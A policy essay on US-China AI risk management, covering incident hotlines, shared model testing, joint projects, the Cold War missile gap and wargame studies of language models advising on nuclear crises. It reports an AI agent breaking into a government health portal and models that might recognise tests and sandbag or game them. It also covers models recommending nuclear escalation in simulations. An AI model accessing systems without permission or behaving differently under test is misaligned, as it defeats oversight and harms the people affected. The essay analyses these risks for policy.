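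At the meeting, Xi called for joint work on AI security risks and for human control of the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump, speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders the same day, rejected rules that would "control and stifle" AI. News agencies disagree on whether he opposed any "robust regulation", as in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), or "globalist regulation", as in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Only the second position would leave room for a firm agreement with Beijing.

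By November 28, neither the US nor the Chinese government had explained how their understanding on military AI would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two leaders' next chance to explain it is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What hotlines can do

Lonergan regards these agreements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They don't restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between the two, and they include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The agreements might therefore improve crisis stability, but they do little about the fear that a rival will become overwhelmingly strong.

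The Cold War measures also started small. Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, traces them to the crises over Berlin and Cuba. During the Cuban crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger, and the ambassador could only pray that he wouldn't stop on the way. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, uses this story to explain why the superpowers set up a direct line in 1963. According to The Watch, the Americans used the line in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow could have taken for hostile. A 1971 agreement added warnings of nuclear accidents and planned missile launches.

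The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further than a telephone line because it set rules for how captains should behave. For example, it forbade them to simulate attacks on each other's ships. Officers of the American and Soviet navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong. CNAS (2021) includes the agreement among the measures that helped the superpowers avoid miscalculation.

The United States and China have copied these arrangements with less success. Doshi (2020) found their maritime agreements less binding, less detailed and less effective than the Soviet-American one. China didn't answer American calls on the presidential hotline after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. It also didn't use the separate defence line during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Ruhl mentions a better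 case from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese army feared a surprise attack. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, Mark Milley, reportedly used the defence line to promise his counterpart that he would warn him before any attack.

Even a message that gets through can be misunderstood. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. CNAS (2024) reports that, in scenario exercises, confidence-building measures for uncrewed weapons sometimes seemed ineffective once a full-blown crisis had begun. Such measures probably help most before then, when officials still believe that an accident is possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also says they are not a panacea, but suggests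 that American and Chinese interests overlap in some areas, including agreements on human involvement in early-warning systems.

Xiao says in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that any such measure requires the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma. Ashford sees the measures as a way to ease the dilemma, and the history supports her. The superpowers set up their hotline because they were bitter enemies.

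### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

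Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. But Chinese investigators who found an American company's AI agent in one of their health databases would have had to guess whether it was malfunctioning or spying. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes American and Chinese experts who warn that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. A call on the defence line between Washington and Beijing requires 48 hours' notice.

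The most detailed plan for a faster channel is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote after the May summit. It proposes a voluntary line between civilian agencies, because governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations sour. The State Department could run the American end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for the leading companies. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Officials would use the line regularly for routine matters so that it would work when an incident occurred.

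The Medicare breach would probably fall outside this plan. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, but the Australian prime minister thought the breach's direct effects were minor. A high threshold keeps officials from receiving too many reports, but even a harmless intrusion can look like espionage. Adding a second, lower threshold would make sense for any AI agent that enters another country's government systems without permission.

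They also want to keep disputes over blame out of the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. That should make the channel easier to agree on, but the receiving government most wants to know about blame. Suppose it finds a foreign AI agent in its network and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. If the other government promptly reports 80 percent of real accidents and falsely reports 20 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents, a report lowers that chance to about 10 percent, while the absence of a report raises it to 63 percent.

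When a channel works, a government that stays silent therefore looks guilty. This is useful if it is guilty, but it may just not know what happened. OpenAI's agent was in the Australian portal months before Canberra heard about it, and a government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. If only 20 percent of accidents led to a prompt report, the same as for attacks, neither a report nor silence would help the receiver tell an accident from an attack. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped, but don't want to wait for better ones. They are probably right, as long as each side tells the other how many accidents it expects to miss.

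The calculation also assumes that attackers seldom lie. If an attacker always claimed its attacks were accidents, the claim would be worthless, so a sender reporting a real accident has to add something a liar would avoid, such as shutting the agent down or handing over its activity logs. But the logs may expose the sender's weaknesses. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du observe in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that reporting a failure hurts whoever reports it, while everybody else benefits. Companies have the same reason not to report failures.

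Officials could settle some of this at regular meetings. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write the notification procedures and review incidents. Their model is the two navies' maritime talks. Doshi thought those talks were weak, but they show that the two countries can keep meeting about a narrow subject when both benefit.

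None of this would have helped Australia, which isn't a party to the channel. An agent that escapes from an American or Chinese company could end up in any country's systems, and a third country that blames the wrong government could draw both the United States and China into a dispute.

### Common tests

A warning channel deals with accidents that have already happened. Common tests could also make rivals less afraid of each other's unreleased models. Suppose American analysts think China's best unreleased model could be anywhere from a year behind their own to six months ahead. A cautious government would prepare for a six-month Chinese lead. If a test that both sides trusted showed that the model was four to eight months behind, the government could stop those preparations.

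The United States and China have something to build on, because CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration of China both examine models before release. In November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for such testing (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the governments agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and that they share some research.

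How much a rival learns depends on what the two sides exchange.

| Shared | What it could settle | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of testing | Whether the other side tests seriously | Little, unless the test questions are themselves dangerous |
| A pass or fail for each model | Whether the model meets a minimum standard | That the model has reached a dangerous level |
| Exact scores | How close the race is | How close the race is |
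| Access to the model | Most of what it can do | Most of what it can do, and perhaps the model itself |

Exact scores are risky because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found, rivals who learn that they are closely matched may drop their precautions. Scores can also help attackers. If a model fails a test of resistance to a particular trick, anyone who sees the result knows to use that trick on it. If it passes a test of hacking a certain kind of power station, they learn that it might be able to hack real ones.

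*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who present this sort of disclosure as an advantage, because safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, and Chinese state media already claim, according to ChinaTalk, that the United States has conflated AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A good first exchange would therefore cover how each side looks for dangers, but not what it finds.

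### A minimum standard

A safety standard could also lead stronger developers to take more precautions. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two fully hostile teams that each know only their own capability run a 33 percent risk of disaster when the importance of capability, *μ*, is 2. If a rule required both teams to keep their safety level at or above 0.5, the model's equations imply that the risk would fall to about 22 percent. About four percentage points of that reduction come directly from making weak teams more careful. The rest comes from stronger teams, which take more precautions because a weak rival can no longer win by dropping all of its own.

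But a rule has this second effect only if the stronger team believes the weaker one is obeying it. Rivals would need inspections, which are difficult, or at least an outside tester whom both trusted.

Developers can also satisfy a rule without becoming safer. The naval treaties between the world wars limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and the great powers promptly built cruisers of about that size. A later treaty restricted the number of cruisers with large guns, so Japan built the *Mogami* class with smaller guns and replaced those guns with large ones after leaving the treaty system. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model that can tell a test from real use might do something similar without anyone having planned it.

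How developers cheat on a common test depends on how the scores are used. If a high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings restrictions, a developer has reason to make its model look weak. If high scores impress investors or deter an enemy, it has reason to train the model on the test. Testers can make both harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them often, but then rivals can't check whether the questions are fair. Above all, developers choose which models to submit, and a test that covered only released models would do little to stop rivals from assuming the worst about secret ones.

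### Paris and the United Nations

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

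It does include a company whose agents have escaped, and a developer is usually the first to know of an escape. An alert from OpenAI to Canberra in June would have arrived sooner than anything sent through Washington. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each developer decide when outsiders may test its models, and a company that signs has no assurance that Google will be as careful.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Such a framework would give a say to countries like Australia that are affected by AI developed elsewhere. Its prospects are poor while the American president opposes global rules, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. A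 UN body could still take modest steps without strong American support, such as publishing a common form for incident reports that the American and Chinese agencies could use with each other.

### Building it together

A joint project would remove much of the reason to race, provided every serious rival joined. Fewer teams meant less risk in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Partners would see each other's progress from the inside, so they would rely less on spying. A country that owned part of the result would also have less to fear from not being first, which is the purpose of sharing the prize in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

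A single joint project can be less likely to cause an accident than several rival ones. If any one project could cause a worldwide disaster, ten projects with an independent 2 percent risk each carry a total risk of about 18 percent, so a single project would be safer even if its own risk were 5 percent. The common objection that a single project is a single point of failure is stronger after something has gone wrong, because nobody else would have an AI good enough to help contain the damage. The objection also applies to seizure, since whoever took over the only project would have no competitor.

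The Baruch Plan of 1946 was a bold attempt at joint control of a dangerous technology. Manuel, in *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, calls the American offer to put nuclear resources under the United Nations "unprecedented and noble". An international authority would have owned or managed the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. The government report behind the plan recommended spreading these plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, everybody would know at once and the others would have plants of their own.

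Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were settled. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

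The plan failed because the two sides disagreed about the order of the steps. The leader wouldn't give up its lead before it could check on the follower, and the follower wouldn't accept checks while the leader kept its lead. China could make the same complaint about a joint AI project. Most of the world's new AI chips have gone to the United States, so Washington could seize a project that used them where they are. Moving many of them to other countries, as the 1946 report proposed for nuclear plants, would reduce that risk. But somebody could copy a finished model without anyone noticing, whereas the seizure of a plant is conspicuous.

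A joint project can leak secrets and end in separate national programs, as the wartime atomic bomb project did. British scientists worked at Los Alamos under a 1943 agreement, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and Britain used what its scientists had learned to build its own bomb by 1952. The United States and Britain had been close wartime allies, so American and Chinese partners could expect at least as much trouble.

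A partner is most tempted to leave when the joint project slows down for safety. Gan assumes that research goes half as fast with a quarter of the computing power. On that assumption, a country that left with all the shared methods and a quarter as many chips as the project could keep pace with a project running at half speed for safety, and would overtake one that had paused. Before the project began, the same country would have had to discover the methods or steal them.

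CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has avoided most of these problems since 1954. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have little to steal and nothing to gain by leaving with a secret. CERN is a poor template for building the most capable AI, because publishing the methods would help more projects reach the frontier. It suits research on controlling AI much better, at least where that research doesn't also make AI more capable. Politics still affects CERN, which ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

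Intelsat, which Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is closer to a frontier AI company because it sold a valuable service and one country had most of the technology. Members' votes depended on their investment, so the American company Comsat began with about 61 percent of the vote. The others accepted this because they got satellite service years before they could have provided it themselves, and because the terms were provisional. The permanent agreement of 1971 capped any member's vote at 40 percent. A leader in AI that wants partners could likewise offer them useful AI at once and a larger say later.

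However, the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, so Intelsat is a model for a project among allies. Such a project would reduce the number of competitors on one side and might make them more careful with each other. But Beijing could easily see it as a coalition formed to win the race.

Partners would also have to decide who could switch the AI on. If the United States and China each held a key and the model ran only when both agreed, neither could use it against the other, but either could shut it down during an emergency. If one key were enough, the arrangement would protect neither country from the other. Giving several countries keys and requiring a majority would avoid the deadlock, but a great power would have to accept that smaller countries could outvote it on a matter of survival. Baruch's rule against vetoes would have required the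 Soviet Union to accept much the same risk.

### One system for both sides

Rivals could rely on the same AI without building it together. Washington and Beijing might both use one system to analyse signals from monitored data centres, or to judge whether a strange cyber incident looked like an accident. Partners could also build an AI jointly and then each run a copy with its own instructions, so they would have no common source of advice.

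A common system would show both governments the same evidence at the same time. The United States and Russia tried this, without AI, at the end of 1999, when they feared that the millennium computer bug might cause false missile warnings. Russian officers sat beside Americans in Colorado for a few weeks and watched the same launch data. The next year the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but the governments disagreed over taxes and legal liability, and the centre never opened.

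If two rivals relied on a shared AI to detect cheating, both would have to trust whoever trained it. A hidden flaw could make it overlook one country's cheating, and today's methods can't reliably rule such a flaw out. A hacker from a third country could mislead both governments by fooling that one system, and an honest mistake by the system would also mislead both at once. Officials who had used it for years might no longer be able to notice that it was wrong.

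The organisation that monitors nuclear tests has a worldwide network of more than 300 stations, which has detected every North Korean test. It gives all member states the same data, but each government uses its own experts to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The United States and China could likewise share sensors and incident reports but analyse them with separately built AI systems and separate staff, so that officials would know at least one analysis was wrong if the two disagreed.

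## How mistaken assumptions reach government decisions

Leaders choosing between racing, negotiating and attacking seldom examine the evidence about a rival themselves. They rely on intelligence estimates, on advice from experts and companies, and increasingly on analysis that officials draft with AI. A wrong assumption can enter through any of these. When the rival works in secret, it is usually hiding the fact that would correct the mistake.

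### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik in 1957, and American intelligence agencies expected hundreds of missiles to follow.

| Date | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possible Soviet ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | 500 |
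| February 1960 | Probable launchers in mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961 | Launchers at that time | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | Launchers in mid-1961 | About 50 |
| Later research | ICBMs the Soviet Union really had | 4 |

The last figure is from Day, in *Of myths and missiles*. The forecasts appear in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review of the mistake. American analysts knew a lot about the missile itself from monitoring its test flights, but almost nothing about how many the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. So they reasoned that the Soviet Union could build ICBMs quickly, had a lot to gain from doing so, and therefore would. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were very cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model. The inference that China must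 be racing to superintelligence because it could, and because the prize is large, is the same kind of argument.

The analysts would have preferred not to give numbers. In a draft note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal", but felt that the threat was so important that they had to give them anyway. According to CIA (1975), the agency scheduled three major estimates for late 1959 because the White House and Congress feared that deployment had already begun somewhere. One estimate from this period, which the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* reproduces, shows how narrow the argument had become. Air Force intelligence expected a number near the top of the range of 140 to 200, but even the bottom was 35 times too high.

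The estimators also concluded that a lack of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". That is reasonable before anyone has searched, but becomes less so as the search expands. Suppose the Soviet Union had 144 launchers, eight at each of 18 sites (analysts later thought eight per site was typical), and American spy planes had photographed a random tenth of the likely territory. The chance of missing every site would be about 15 percent (0.9 to the power of 18). Photographs showing no sites would be fairly good evidence against a force of that size, although they couldn't rule out one or two sites.

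Some of the people who defended the high numbers also benefited from them. The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own, and Day describes its generals arguing that Soviet ICBMs could be anywhere nobody had photographed yet. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that fear of a Soviet lead also suited the Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960. One of them, John F. Kennedy, attacked the government over the gap before and during his campaign. In July 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed him on Soviet missiles, among other subjects. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him that this was a question for the Defense Department. The intelligence agencies estimated Soviet forces but did not compare them with American ones, so politicians and journalists made the comparison themselves.

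New evidence finally led to a "sharp downward revision" in the estimate of September 1961. The declassified text, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, includes a dissent by the Air Force's intelligence chief, who still believed the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers. One of his four main reasons was that its aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. But Khrushchev had been bluffing, and he wanted Americans to draw this conclusion.

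By then the belief had helped to justify a large American build-up. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

### How the race story spread

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a new Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote its proposal for a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted long-term government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies.

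The recommendation itself included no estimate of how close China was to AGI and no evidence that China had a similar programme. The commission had plenty of evidence that the Chinese government supported AI in general, which was a good reason to watch China closely but a weak one for assuming that it was racing to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces. This doesn't prove that his advice was insincere, but Congress had reason to ask for evidence from people with less at stake.

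In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Transformer, which retells this story from the New Yorker, adds that one official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

Transformer's 2026 investigation gives several examples of technology companies and investors citing competition with China in policy debates. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal,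 including one to relax copyright rules on training data.

Military suppliers used the argument too. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company, Scale AI, won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. Transformer doesn't show that the warnings caused the spending, and the Pentagon might have wanted more AI anyway. In January 2025 Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later he co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that other great powers would not let anyone win.

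The investigation describes how the premise of a race with China survived a change of government. Under President Biden, officials who feared that China would beat the United States to AGI restricted its access to chips, as Anthropic also recommended. Under President Trump, several officials dismissed imminent AGI and wanted to spread American technology around the world, which suited Nvidia. Both sides claimed to know how to win the race. As in the argument over 140 or 200 missiles, they could disagree fiercely without questioning the premise they shared.

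Transformer's article draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 study that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues. The study treats technology companies and their allies as power brokers between Washington and Beijing. It traces how they used the race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, policies that don't all benefit the same companies. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms, because it wins them government patronage.

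### The defenders' reply

People who believe in the race can answer that a company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. Transformer accepts that some of them are true believers with legitimate concerns. Critics of the race also have connections and interests. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research institutes that the article describes as shaping Biden's policy, as the article discloses.

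A country can also want a lead in AI for reasons unrelated to Chinese plans for AGI. The Hudson Institute's *America's AI Challenge* argues that the United States has to "shape and win the race" to remain the leading military and economic power. The evidence discussed in an earlier section that Beijing isn't trying to build superintelligence first hardly affects this argument.

The history of missile estimates also offers defenders some support. The analysts who greatly overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs had been about right about medium-range missiles, for which the Soviet Union had roughly 250 to 300 launchers. Later in the 1960s, American intelligence repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would add, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States. A government that had learned from the missile gap to discount every warning would have missed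 this buildup.

These are good reasons to prepare for a Chinese programme, but they don't justify telling Congress that one exists. Officials are more likely to match their preparations to the threat when they know which parts of the story are guesses.

### Three reports from one source

Officials often become more confident when several reports agree, but the reports may all come from the same source. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a secret programme, or odds of 1 to 9. It then receives three reports, each three times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. If the reports are independent, each one triples the odds, bringing them to 27 to 9, a probability of 75 percent. If all three repeat one source, the odds triple only once and become 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent.

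If one report multiplies the odds by *r*, then *k* independent reports of the same strength multiply them by *r* to the power of *k*, while *k* copies of one report multiply them only by *r*. Many real cases fall in between. If the second and third reports each add a little new evidence and multiply the odds by only 1.5, the probability is about 43 percent. A government that would attack if it were 60 percent sure would therefore act on three independent reports, but not on three copies or three overlapping reports.

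Secrecy makes officials more likely to mistake reports from one informant for independent evidence, because agencies hide their sources from one another and officials can't always check whether two reports share an informant. The missile estimators had a different problem, since the agencies shared all their evidence. In 1958 and 1959 the CIA also consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles, who could catch errors of reasoning but whose opinions were hardly independent evidence about what was in Siberia.

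Criticism of the race story should be discounted in the same way. Transformer's article, the April study it draws on and *The Most Dangerous Fiction* all share authors, and Rendall and colleagues cite the April study. A reader who counted these as four independent findings would be too confident that companies had invented the race.

### An assumption fixed in law

A law can keep an assumption in force after the evidence has changed. Several policymakers who wanted to regulate the most powerful AI models chose a simple way to identify them, the amount of computing power used in training. Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, uses the same number to define a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic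 risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

These thresholds are useful because a developer can calculate how much computing power training will use before it begins, and can't lower that figure by teaching a model to do badly on a test. But they assume that a dangerous model will need at least the threshold amount, and by Kaplan's account some leading Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A rule meant to catch only the few leading models could therefore miss some of them.

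If algorithms keep becoming six times more efficient each year, a legal threshold for computing power will be ten times too high about 15 months after the law passes. Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but the law would then also cover many weaker models whose developers use computing power less efficiently.

Both laws allow for revision. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate models that fall below it, and SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027. The cyber test in Trump's June 2026 order is closer to the danger officials care about, but developers can learn to manipulate such tests. A government could choose which models to test first based on the computing power used to train them, then use the test results to decide which rules apply.

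### When officials ask an AI

Armed forces and foreign ministries have begun to use language models to plan scenarios and suggest courses of action. Most nuclear powers have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a leader who makes the final decision may still be choosing from options that an AI drafted.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear war. Those models are now very old, and newer studies have tested more recent ones, but none includes the best models of December 2026.

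The think tank CSIS and Scale AI have built two large tests of the foreign policy advice that AI models give. The earlier one, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on 400 scenarios, varying the countries to produce 66,473 questions. Three models, from Alibaba, Google and Meta, recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models often gave China and Russia less aggressive advice than they gave the United States and Britain.

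In the later test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, again with different countries in the leading role. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 percent (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use.

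The answers were also unstable. When the researchers asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer each time for only 43 percent of questions. For 24 percent of questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an official who asked only once would not have noticed. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different forces and doctrines. The researchers had no answers from human experts for comparison, so the test can't show whether people would be steadier or more restrained.

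*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

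At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The models also misread each other. GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four games without a deadline, but it escalated much further and won six of the eight games with one. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and thought a nuclear threat GPT-5.2 hadn't carried out might be a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a far more serious threat and won. Payne also built in accidents, which replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened through these accidents.

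The setting encouraged some of this aggression. The games had winners, and some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. No people played under the same rules, and real leaders have more to lose than a game. So the simulation is weak evidence of how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war, but better evidence that a model's apparent restraint in one situation may not carry over to another.

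### Whether better instructions solve the problem

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict these models are premature. They repeated part of the 2024 wargame with a small model from the French company Mistral and tried a few simple changes. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero lowered its average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling it instead to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting lowered the score by 57 percent and ended its use of nuclear weapons.

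The study tested only one small model, with ten simulations for each change, but the result is plausible and the changes are easy to make. The result also suggests that a model's advice depends heavily on what its user wants. An official convinced that a rival only understands strength could presumably write an instruction that pushes the answers toward escalation. He would then get his own assumption back as analysis. Less escalation isn't always better either, since a government that faces a real attack needs to know about it.

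A model's advice can also depend on the language it works in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing an opponent that couldn't retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When it was given the same English text but told to reason in one language or the other, it recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs in English and 37 percent in Japanese. An American and a Japanese ministry could therefore give the same model the same facts and receive different advice.

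### One model in many offices

In Touchent's test, five models from five companies recommended a launch in nearly every condition. This is partly because the instructions presented the decision as a board game, with winning as the goal and launching as the surest way to win. But the result shows that a government can buy models from several companies and still get the same answer from all of them. In the CSIS test, all eight models almost always advised states against seeking nuclear weapons. That is probably good advice, but an official shouldn't count it as eight independent opinions.

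A mistaken assumption is more dangerous when several agencies use the same model. Suppose three agencies each assess whether a rival's military exercise hides preparations for an attack, and each has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If their errors are independent, all three will raise a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time. If they use the same model and so make the same errors, all three will do so 10 percent of the time. A minister who sees three agencies agree may then be more confident in the false alarm than if only one had raised it.

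Asking a model the same question many times reveals random errors, such as those in the CSIS test, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. To find that kind of mistake, somebody has to compare the model's answer with evidence or analysis from another source.

Rival governments could make the same mistake if they happened to use the same AI model, even without agreeing to. If that model tended to interpret precautions as preparations for an attack, its assessments could lead both governments to raise their alert levels. Each would then see the other's alert as confirmation that the other side was preparing to attack.

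Language models also learn from published text, which now contains many claims that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. A model could repeat this claim to an official, who might mistake it for an independent assessment even though it came from sources the official had already heard. None of these studies tested for this.

### The school in Minab

During the 2026 war on Iran, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

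The system reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The cause matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the information about the school was out of date, people working without AI could have made the same mistake, though perhaps more slowly and with more time to notice it. If the software misread accurate information, newer information would not have helped. If officers ignored a warning, the fault lay in how they used the system. More than one of these explanations may be true, and nobody outside the investigation can yet tell how much AI contributed.

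### Catching mistakes earlier

A small group of technical specialists got the missile gap right more than a year before the official estimate did. Its members came from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Security Agency, so no single service controlled its findings. According to a declassified history published by the Defense Department, the group first met in February 1960 and had concluded by April that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. Its chairman briefed Dulles, but the estimate of 140 to 200 launchers remained largely unchanged until 1961. Because independent staff are not enough, a government could also require the analysts who wrote an estimate to answer such a finding in writing, and send both the finding and the answer to decision-makers.

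For AI, these specialists would need to be able to test models and examine data centres without relying on the companies for expertise or access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, relies on companies for access. The specialists could also ask for the evidence behind a claim about China before it reaches Congress.

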